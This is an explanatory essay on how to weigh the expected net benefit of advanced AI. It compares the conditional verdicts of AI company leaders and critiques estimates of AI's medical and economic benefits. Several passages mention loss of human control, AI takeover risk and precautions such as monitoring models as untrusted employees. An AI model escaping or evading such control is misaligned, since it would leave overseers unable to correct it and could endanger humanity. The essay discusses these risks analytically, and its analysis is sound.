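# The expected net benefit of advanced AI, and how its developers describe it

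## What it means to say that AI will be a net benefit

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as writing, programming or planning an experiment. A handful of companies train the most capable systems. Their leaders say that AI could cure diseases and multiply wealth, and many of them also say that it could lead to human extinction. Expected net benefit combines these predictions into one judgement by weighting each possible outcome by its likelihood, adding up the results, and comparing the total with what would have happened otherwise.

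AI developers often predict both large benefits and catastrophic risks in the same document. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) could bring abundance, a much faster economy and new scientific knowledge. It also promised to operate as if the risks were existential. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and told investors that AI could bring leaps in curing diseases and raise productivity in every sector, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The same filing mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, quoted alongside the company's founding mission of benefiting humanity. At Google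 DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expected significant benefits from AGI but also a risk of incidents severe enough to harm humanity as a whole. The heads of all three companies signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Predictions of a splendid future and of a disaster contradict each other only if someone makes both with certainty. A person can give a 60% chance to the first and a 10% chance to the second, leaving 30% for everything in between. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. Of those who answered the relevant question, 64% gave some probability both to extremely good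 and to extremely bad long-run results. These beliefs don't by themselves explain a decision to build AI. Someone who holds both and builds it must also think that the good side outweighs the bad, or that refusing to build would not help, and these are separate judgements.

### The formula and an example

List the possible outcomes, so that exactly one of them will happen. Give each a probability *p* and a value *v*, and let *B* be the value of the baseline, the alternative with which the future is to be compared. Then

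Expected net benefit = (*p*₁ × *v*₁) + (*p*₂ × *v*₂) + … + (*p*ₙ × *v*ₙ) − *B*

A positive result means that building AI is better on average than the baseline. When the baseline is also uncertain, as it usually is, *B* is itself a sum of probabilities times values.

Take three outcomes with invented numbers, and set the baseline at zero:

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
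| Good | 60% | +10 | +6 |
| Neutral | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | 10% | −100 | −10 |
| Total | 100% | | −4 |

The expected value is negative even though the good outcome is six times as likely as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe were worth −50 instead of −100, with the same probabilities, the total would be 6 − 5 = +1. Two people can therefore agree on how likely each outcome is but disagree on whether the expected value is positive, because they disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be. If the catastrophe stays at −100 but becomes less likely, with the probability taken from it going to the neutral outcome, the total reaches zero at a 6% chance of catastrophe, which is the break-even risk for these numbers.

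The formula needs finite values. OpenAI described the stakes of superintelligence as "boundless downside and boundless upside", which is surely rhetoric, but taken literally it would leave the formula without an answer, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. Anyone who wants to judge the net benefit has to say how large the upside is compared with the downside in a common unit, such as money, years of healthy life or, more vaguely, wellbeing, and that is a moral judgement as much as a technical one. The formula also treats a 10% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 10, but someone who thinks that nobody should gamble with everything at once may reject a bet even if its expected value is positive.

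### Five claims that sound alike

"AI will be a net benefit" can mean any of the following:

1. Good outcomes are likelier than bad ones.
2. The expected value is positive.
3. The typical person gains.
4. The result will be good if people take certain precautions.
5. The result will be better than if someone else builds the technology.

The distinction between likelihood and expected value in the table above also applies to the survey. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48.4% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The 68.3% figure doesn't show how many respondents thought AI was worth the risk, because they were asked how probable each kind of outcome was, not how many good futures it would take to make up for one extinction.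 An optimist who gives extinction a 5% chance could expect AI to be either a net benefit or a net harm, depending on how they weigh the outcomes.

The total can also be positive when most people are worse off. If one person in ten gains 100 and the other nine lose 4 each, the sum is +64, but the typical person has lost. Developers do worry about this. In *Our principles*, OpenAI said that a future in which power is spread among people would be much better than one in which a small handful of companies control superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that even if very capable AI posed no security threat and simply took part in the economy, it could cause mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth. OpenAI's stated mission, that AGI should benefit "all of humanity", is a stronger promise than a positive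 total, because the total can be positive even if many people lose.

Amodei's verdict is conditional. He wrote that the risks can be overcome "if we act decisively and carefully", that in that case the odds are good, and that a hugely better world lies on the other side. This doesn't tell us how likely we are to act that way, which can determine whether building AI is a good bet. Suppose the three-outcome table describes a world without precautions, worth −4, and good precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 2%, with the difference going to the neutral outcome. The world with precautions is then worth 6 − 2 = +4, so building AI is a good bet only for someone who thinks the precautions are more likely than not to be taken. Anthropic has not treated this as settled. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reported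 for the Associated Press that the company told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The essay and the filing can both be sincere if the essay describes the world with precautions and the filing describes the chance that they won't be taken.

Comparing a developer's project with a rival's changes the baseline from no AI to the AI that the rival would build. OpenAI argued in its Charter, a statement of principles, that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence AGI's effect on society, and that advocacy alone would not be enough. Suppose that a less careful company would otherwise build the same system, with a 15% chance of catastrophe and a 55% chance of the good outcome. That future is worth 5.5 − 15 = −9.5. A developer whose own project is worth −4 would improve the expected outcome by 5.5 if it built the system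 in the rival's place, but its project would still be worse in expectation than no AI. So a developer can say "it is better that we do it" and believe that the technology is a net harm. The calculation assumes that the rival really would build the system and that joining the race doesn't make everyone less careful, and both assumptions need separate evidence.

### Baseline and horizon

Claims that AI will be a net benefit have three common baselines: a world that never builds advanced AI, a world that builds it later, and a world in which somebody else builds it. AI could be a net benefit compared with one of these but not another. OpenAI wrote that, because the upside is so great, it thought stopping the development of AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. Someone could agree and still want a ten-year delay, since the sentence compares AGI with its permanent absence. OpenAI's text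 is compatible with some delay, because it also said that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important, partly to give society time to adapt.

A world without advanced AI has its own harms and risks, which the comparison has to count. People in it would keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured, and it would still face the risks of pandemic and nuclear war. Leaving these out makes AI look worse than it is. It is also a mistake to credit AI with improvements in medicine that researchers would have made without it.

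The horizon is the period over which one counts benefits and harms. Ten years suits the developers' claims because they expect so much to happen in that time. In January 2026, Amodei thought the kind of AI that concerned him could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. Shah and colleagues found it plausible that powerful systems would exist by 2030. Cures, economic growth or a disaster could therefore begin within the decade. But extinction in the eighth year would remove every year after it, not just the last two of the decade.

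Whether a longer horizon favours caution depends on what the alternative to having AI now is. Suppose an ordinary year for humanity is worth 1, and AI adds another 1 to each year. If the alternative is never to have AI, then over ten years the gain from AI is 10 and the loss from immediate extinction is 10. Over a hundred years both are 100, so the longer horizon doesn't change the balance. If the alternative is equally good AI that arrives ten years later, the gain from having it now is ten years of benefits, worth 10, over any horizon of ten years or more, while the loss from extinction over a hundred years is at least 100. Much of the disagreement between people who want to go fast and people who want to wait comes from which horizon and alternative they choose, and from the moral question of whether the lives of people who would never be born count as a loss.

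### Who is speaking, and about what

A developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The developers whose views matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A developer's official documents, its leaders' essays and its employees' personal opinions are three different kinds of evidence. Academic researchers are a further group. Grace and colleagues sampled people who had published at leading AI venues, so their results do not represent any company's opinion.

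The speakers also mean different things by advanced AI. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Shah and colleagues used a level of AGI that equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which leaves out plumbing and surgery. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term in the AI Impacts surveys, is more demanding because it requires unaided machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone puts them to work. Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks through a computer, and runs in millions of copies. A date or danger predicted for one of these kinds of AI does not necessarily apply to another.

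Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's future. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Kauk (2026) reused their question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The question therefore also covers a world in which everyone survives but people permanently lose control of their future.

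P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collected three estimates from people who work or have worked at the developers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates are not directly comparable because their time frames and conditions differ, and one person could hold all three. For example, if the chance of getting neither regulation nor a slowdown were one in seven, the 70% would add only ten percentage points to the overall risk.

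AI systems' capabilities were uneven in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that an OpenAI model for security work found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, and that OpenAI restricted the model to approved customers. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company also judged that its new general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities and was its first public release at the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

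## What the heads of AI companies conclude, and on what conditions

Most heads of AI companies conclude that advanced AI is worth building, and most of them attach a condition. They don't give the probabilities and values needed to calculate expected net benefit. To compare their conclusions, we need to know what baseline each uses, what period each considers, and what has to go right.

### What signing the 2023 extinction statement meant

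The non-profit Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI and now leads Microsoft's AI division. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

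The statement's signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction "should be a global priority", but they gave no probability or date, committed to no policy, and did not ask anyone to stop building AI. The Center for AI Safety wanted to make worries about extinction easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign, as could someone who puts it at 50%, because even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. The press release's headline described the risk as "on scale with nuclear war", but the signatories had agreed only that both deserve priority.

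The signatures are therefore good evidence that these leaders took the risk of extinction seriously in 2023. They don't show whether the leaders thought extinction was likely, or whether they thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risk.

### Altman and the limits of acceptable risk

Altman had published his own conclusion three months earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Writing for OpenAI, he argued that the upside was too great to give up AGI forever, but that success was "far from guaranteed". He said the company would significantly change its release plans if the balance between the good and bad effects of releasing models shifted. He also thought it might at some point be important to have independent reviews before training new systems, and for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast their computing power grew, but he did not make further development depend on either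 measure.

OpenAI's leaders extended the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes a 2023 post in which Altman, president Greg Brockman and then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever justified building it despite the risks. They wanted the public to set its limits and goals democratically.

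In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "the future can be vastly better than the present". He expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He suggested that developers first solve the alignment problem, which he described as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. They should then, he wrote, make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. He acknowledged that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but he didn't mention extinction. He compared the future with the present rather than with a future without superintelligence.

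In 2026, OpenAI continued to attach conditions to its optimism. In the company's April statement of principles, Altman described widespread flourishing but added that "this outcome is not guaranteed". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, said powerful systems must remain safe, aligned with human intent and subject to human control.

In October, Sam Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, according to Reuters' *AI benefits warrant accepting some risks, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*. He expected people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with the technology. He was arguing against a world in which a single laboratory keeps the technology and hands out its benefits in order to prevent hacking, scams and other misuse. His baseline was therefore AI under tight central control,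 not a world without AI.

"Orders of magnitude" is the closest Altman comes to a ratio of benefit to harm, but it doesn't settle the expected value. If people do a thousand good things worth 1 each and one bad thing worth −10,000, the total is −9,000. Altman seems to see this problem, since PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Says AI’s Benefits Are Worth ‘Bad Things Happening’* (2026) reports that he does not accept "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control to AI. That leaves open what he would do about a small chance of such a loss, which no developer can eliminate while still building the system.

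On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, and a rule that developers must show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI favoured setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would prefer not to build superintelligence if doing so meant giving up human control over the future.

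*The Gentle Singularity* proposed solving alignment and then distributing superintelligence widely. OpenAI no longer thinks solving alignment is enough, because even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding, in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The company also says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control to it. But that preference doesn't settle whether to build it when the company might keep control or lose it, and OpenAI hasn't said how high the probability of losing control would have to be for it to refuse.

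### Google DeepMind and the conditional verdict

The plainest conditional verdict is in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, where Shah and colleagues wrote that AGI's "tremendous benefits" outweigh the risks of significant harm, "provided appropriate precautionary measures are taken". Hassabis did not co-write the paper, but his co-founder Shane Legg did. Hassabis expressed a similar view on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, where he declined to put a number on the chance of catastrophe, said it was not negligible, and recommended cautious optimism.

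The paper has a section on the benefits of AGI, which covers higher living standards, faster scientific discovery and lower barriers to innovation. Several of its figures are enormous:

- Society gets back at least $4 for every dollar spent on innovation, and plausibly more than $20 after counting health benefits and gains abroad.
- Raising everyone to a respectable living standard in a developed country would mean a tenfold increase in world output, worth about $13,500 trillion at a 5% discount rate. An extra $675 trillion of income every year, forever, has the same value.
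- Teaching every child basic skills would make world output 56% higher by 2100 than on the current path, and add $732 trillion over the rest of the century.

These figures show how much there is to gain, not how much AGI would deliver. The $732 trillion is the value of teaching every child basic skills by any means, and Shah and colleagues don't estimate AGI's share of it. Their direct evidence is much more modest. In one large experiment, for example, practising with GPT-4 improved people's performance on mathematics problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They also don't compare the benefits with an estimate of expected harm, so the section supports the claim that the potential benefits are large but not that they outweigh the harm.

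Whether it does depends on how likely the precautions are. Let *G* be the net gain from building AGI if the condition holds, *L* the net loss if it fails, both measured against the same baseline, and *q* the probability that it holds. Then

Expected net benefit = *q* × *G* − (1 − *q*) × *L*

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*). Suppose the gain with adequate precautions is 4 and the loss without them is 1. AGI is then worth building when the chance of adequate precautions exceeds 20%. If the loss is 36 instead, that chance has to exceed 90%. The DeepMind sentence includes no value for *q*, so someone could agree with it and still expect AGI to do more harm than good.

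The word "appropriate" is also a problem, because if it means "sufficient to make the benefits outweigh the risks", the verdict is true by definition. It becomes a substantial claim only when someone says which precautions would suffice. Shah and colleagues describe many candidates, such as using AI to help supervise AI and monitoring models as if they were untrusted employees. But they call the approach a research agenda with many open problems, and they think governance is at least as important as the technical work. A malicious user blocked by one company can switch to another that doesn't block dangerous uses. Meeting the condition therefore depends partly on unfinished research and partly on companies that DeepMind doesn't control.

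Shah and colleagues compare building AGI with never building it, which would avoid its harms but lose its benefits. They place the burden of proof on those who would give up the benefits, which they say requires "significant evidence and careful consideration". Yet they also argue that severe harms call for precautions before the evidence is clear. These two principles conflict when a precaution would sacrifice large benefits and the evidence for it is weak. They recommend a careful cost-benefit analysis for safety measures that would limit the benefits, but don't provide one for their own overall verdict.

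### Amodei's conditions

In early 2025, Amodei was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, not a probability that the result will be good. In the same conversation, he said that AI systems acting on their own could threaten all of humanity.

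His conditions for a good result are the most detailed of any leader's. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), asked for government action in five areas. For public safety he took the regulation of aircraft as his model. Qualified third parties would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
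- loss of control
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government could then block a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

For the economy, Amodei wanted better measurement of job losses, incentives for employers to keep staff, and insurance for people forced into lower-paid work. He thought long-term income support would probably be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. To protect civil liberties, he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the country and ending the government's bulk purchases of personal data. He also wanted a coalition of democracies to share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and coordinate safety rules.

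In the remaining area, scientific innovation, he wanted less delay. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he feared that a flood of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm it. At the current speed, only drugs that enter the process in the first two or three years of the next decade would reach patients by the end of it. This condition is meant to bring benefits forward, while most of the others are meant to limit harm.

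Amodei's conditions are easier to check than "appropriate precautionary measures", because anyone can see whether a country has passed a testing law. But he doesn't say which of the five areas are essential, or whether building powerful AI would still be worthwhile if governments acted on only two of them. His own timetable also gives reason to doubt that governments will act in time, because he thought powerful AI likely if existing trends continued for another year or two, and wrote that Congress can take several years to act. He called the rapid adoption of sensible policies "aspirational but realistic", which expresses hope rather than a probability.

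### Musk, Zuckerberg, Suleyman and LeCun

Elon Musk attaches no clear condition. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and that July he launched his own AI company, xAI. At a conference in March 2024 he guessed that AI had a 10–20% chance of ending humanity, but thought the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one. When xAI presented its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. His wish to see it is a personal preference and has no bearing on whether humanity would gain.

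In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was extremely optimistic about progress. He wanted to give everyone a superintelligent assistant for their own goals, and contrasted this with a future in which a central system automates all valuable work and people live on a share of its output. He expected the choice between these futures to be made by the end of the decade. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models it released openly, but he didn't discuss extinction.

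Suleyman's support for superintelligence depends on the kind of system developers build. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), he supported very capable AI for problems such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, as long as it stayed within limits and served people. He opposed building an unlimited, highly autonomous system.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found his own company in late 2025, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He has long argued that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and that an intelligent machine would not want to dominate people unless someone built it to. Rapid progress in language models counts against the first claim, but the second could hold even for a machine that surpassed every human. If LeCun is right about the second,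 most of the expected harm from catastrophe disappears, and ordinary engineering can deal with what remains.

### The verdicts compared

Most of the speakers did not state a baseline outright, so the last column infers one from what they argued against.

| Speaker | Date | Verdict | Horizon | Condition | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman for OpenAI | February 2023 | Upside too great to stop AGI forever | None | Society and developers get it right | AGI never built |
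| Altman | June 2025 | Future can be vastly better | The 2030s | Solve alignment, then spread access | The present |
| Altman in PYMNTS | October 2026 | Benefits justify some bad events | None | No catastrophic risks | AI held by one laboratory |
| OpenAI in NDTV Profit | November 2026 | Build superintelligence only if people keep control | None | Capability limits and proven safeguards | Superintelligence never built |
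| Amodei | June 2026 | Incredible benefits, real but manageable risks | Powerful AI likely in one or two years | Government action in five areas | Powerful AI with slow or weak policy |
| Google DeepMind, in Shah and colleagues | 2025 | Benefits outweigh risks | Powerful AI plausible by 2030 | "Appropriate" precautions | AGI never built |
| Musk | July 2025 | Most likely good | None | None | Unclear |
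| Zuckerberg | July 2025 | Extremely optimistic | Rest of the 2020s | Reduce risks, empower individuals | Centrally controlled superintelligence |
| Suleyman | November 2025 | Good within limits | None | Limited autonomy, service to people | Unlimited superintelligence |
| LeCun | October 2024 | Threat to humanity is unfounded | None | Ordinary engineering | Unclear |

Four of the ten verdicts compare one way of building or governing advanced AI with another. Zuckerberg, for example, may be right that personal assistants would be better than a central system, but this doesn't show that either would be better than no superintelligence. No row compares AI now with equally good AI ten years later, the comparison that matters most to people who want a delay. Amodei came closest to making it in September 2026, when he called on the industry to slow down, and Reuters reports that Altman publicly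 endorsed his position.

### Who changed their verdict between 2023 and late 2026

None of these leaders stopped thinking that advanced AI was worth building, but their conditions changed, Altman's most of all. In 2023 he suggested reviews and limits that might become important at some point. By November 2026 he wanted limits on how intelligent the systems could be. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he said it would be "very bad" if developers and the rest of the world treated the next four years like the last four.

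Amodei kept his conditional optimism but asked for much stronger rules. By his own account, Anthropic favored transparency in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and in 2025 it supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026 Amodei wanted governments to have the power to block a release. He added that the most powerful systems might eventually resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, in which case even these rules might be too weak.

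The evidence of change is weaker for the others. Hassabis signed the extinction statement in 2023 and was still cautiously optimistic in 2025. Suleyman also signed it, and by 2025 he had specified what kind of superintelligence he would oppose. Meta was absent from the list of signatories, and although Zuckerberg later mentioned new safety concerns, his warning was much weaker than the statement. Musk asked for a pause and then built a competitor, but this doesn't necessarily show that his expectations changed, since someone can want AI to arrive later and still expect it to be good. In both 2023 and 2024, LeCun rejected the idea that AI would threaten humanity.

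## How the benefits are estimated

Company leaders usually describe AI's benefits in words, but the benefits can also be estimated numerically in two ways. One is to imagine a very capable AI and ask what would slow it down. The other is to look at the tasks people do now and ask how many of them AI could make cheaper. The first method has produced a forecast of a century of medical progress within a decade, and the second a productivity gain of less than 1% over the same period. Much of the gap arises because the first forecast is based on a system nobody had yet built, while the second is based on roughly the chatbots of 2023.

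### Reasoning from capability

The best-known estimate of the first kind is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It describes what the world might look like five to ten years after powerful AI arrives "if everything goes right", so it describes the value of a good outcome but doesn't estimate its probability. Amodei set aside the question of when powerful AI would arrive and called his predictions guesses.

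His starting point is a question that economists ask about labour and machinery: how much does one more unit help? An air force with too few planes gains nothing from more pilots. In the same way, extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short. Amodei lists five limits:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
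- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

He expects these limits to bind tightly at first, and AI to find ways around most of them over time.

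His argument about biology then has four steps:

1. Researchers make about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or mRNA vaccines, and these arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology.
2. With many more talented researchers, the rate of such discoveries could rise at least tenfold.
3. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from them.
4. Powerful AI could therefore deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

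The argument depends mostly on the second step. Amodei supports it by pointing out that a small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes in general. Many of the successful projects were also small and unfashionable, so money wasn't the main obstacle.

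This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from famous successes. In hindsight, someone could have thought of CRISPR sooner, but it is hard to count the ideas that looked equally good and failed in the laboratory. The same people may also succeed repeatedly because an early success brings them money and good students. Adding researchers also doesn't raise the rate of progress in proportion. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Amodei could reply that the AI researchers he describes would be better as well as more numerous.

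The third step affects the estimate more than it seems to. Suppose the major discoveries drive half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half continues at its old pace. Progress then runs at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the usual rate, and five to ten years bring about 28 to 55 years' worth. To get the full 50 to 100, the other half of biology has to speed up tenfold too.

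#### Experiments and trials

Amodei says biologists often object that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more data or improve its quality. He answers that powerful AI would be a virtual biologist that designs experiments, invents new ways of measuring things, and directs robots or human assistants. That would remove the shortage of good ideas, but the experiments would still take time.

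A simple formula shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share *s* of a project *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*)

If AI speeds up 70% of the work in a project tenfold, the whole project goes only 2.7 times as fast. Even if that 70% took no time, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast. Amodei accepts this limit, which is why he doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a year. He relies instead on running many projects at once. This can produce ten times as many new drugs without making any of them arrive sooner, but an estimate with a ten-year horizon excludes a drug that arrives in year eleven.

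This matters most for clinical trials. In the 2024 essay, Amodei argued that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he allowed about a year for a drug that works very well. In his June 2026 warning about slow drug approval, he assumed the usual seven to eight years. Both estimates can be right if the first is for excellent drugs, but the ten-year forecast then depends heavily on how many drugs are excellent and whether regulators change their rules. COVID was also a favourable case, because so many people were catching it that trials could quickly show whether a vaccine worked. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might need years of follow-up to show whether the drug worked.

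A broader objection is that data and social factors may hold progress back so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Amodei says the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias, whom he considers careful thinkers, have raised this possibility, though he doesn't think they fully believe it. He finds it implausible because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve faster. But that doesn't show whether they would solve them ten times faster or only twice as fast.

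#### Cancer and lifespan

Amodei's forecasts for particular diseases are easier to check than the general claim. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and concludes that human scientists are on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, the death rate would fall by 87% in 100 years, so "most" is right. But he also thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible, and at 2% a year even 95% would take about 148 years. After 50 years, the lower end of his range, the death rate would have fallen by only 64%. It would also fall by about 18% in ten years without powerful AI, so that part of the gain is not a benefit of AI.

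He also suggests that human lifespan could double to 150, because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. As he acknowledges, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, while the next would require slowing ageing. Some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, which is some evidence that ageing can be slowed in animals. But even if AI found a treatment that worked in people, nobody could confirm within ten years that they would live to 150.

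### Reasoning from tasks

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, started from work that people already do. He wanted to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. His central formula is

Productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

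If tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, this frees 0.5% of the economy's resources, which can then produce something else. The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that links improvements in parts of an economy to its total output. It works well for small changes. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate goes as follows:

1. AI could help with about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance.
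2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of these within ten years. This gives 19.9% × 23%, or about 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would cut the labour cost of these tasks by about 27%. Labour is only a little over half of the total cost, so the total cost would fall by 14.4%.
4. The productivity gain is 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66%.

That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave an upper limit of 0.71%, so the revision hardly changed the result. Acemoglu thought even the revised estimate might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. Some later gains would have to come from harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for this lowered his estimate to about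 0.53%.

#### Which assumptions have aged badly

The 19.9% comes from a 2023 assessment of what language models and the software built around them could do. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology with different costs. AI systems have since become able to carry out long computer tasks with less supervision, so both figures probably understate how much work AI could affect by the mid-2030s. The productivity estimate is very sensitive to these figures. If AI affected half of all tasks and cut their cost by 30%, productivity would rise by 15% over ten years, about 23 times Acemoglu's estimate. That would add about 1.4% a year, which would be a very large change for a rich country but far less than a century of progress in a decade.

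Acemoglu also leaves out most of what AI might do for research. The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* calls this the paper's biggest problem, because the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones. The essay argues that productivity growth might double if more fields could make discoveries with computing-heavy methods. This is a fair objection to using 0.66% as a forecast of everything AI will do. But Acemoglu was looking only ten years ahead, and a discovery usually takes years to become a product in use.

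Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied Acemoglu's framework to more occupations and assumed stronger effects on them. Its central estimate was that AI would make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075 than it would otherwise be. The 2035 figure is more than twice Acemoglu's ten-year estimate but still small, and the boost to growth fades once businesses have adopted the tools.

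#### Models that allow explosive growth

Growth can't explode in Acemoglu's formula, because AI can at most eliminate the cost of every task. The models that allow explosive growth add a feedback loop. New ideas make an economy richer, but a richer economy can't quickly produce more human researchers. If AI can do the research, a richer economy can buy chips to run more AI researchers, whose ideas make it richer still.

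Whether growth then accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose output doubles in ten years, and the economy can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second will take 10 × 1.5 / 2 = 7.5 years and the third about 5.6, so growth will accelerate. If each takes three times as much, the second will take 15 years and the third 22.5, so growth will slow down. Nobody knows which case better describes an economy with AI researchers.

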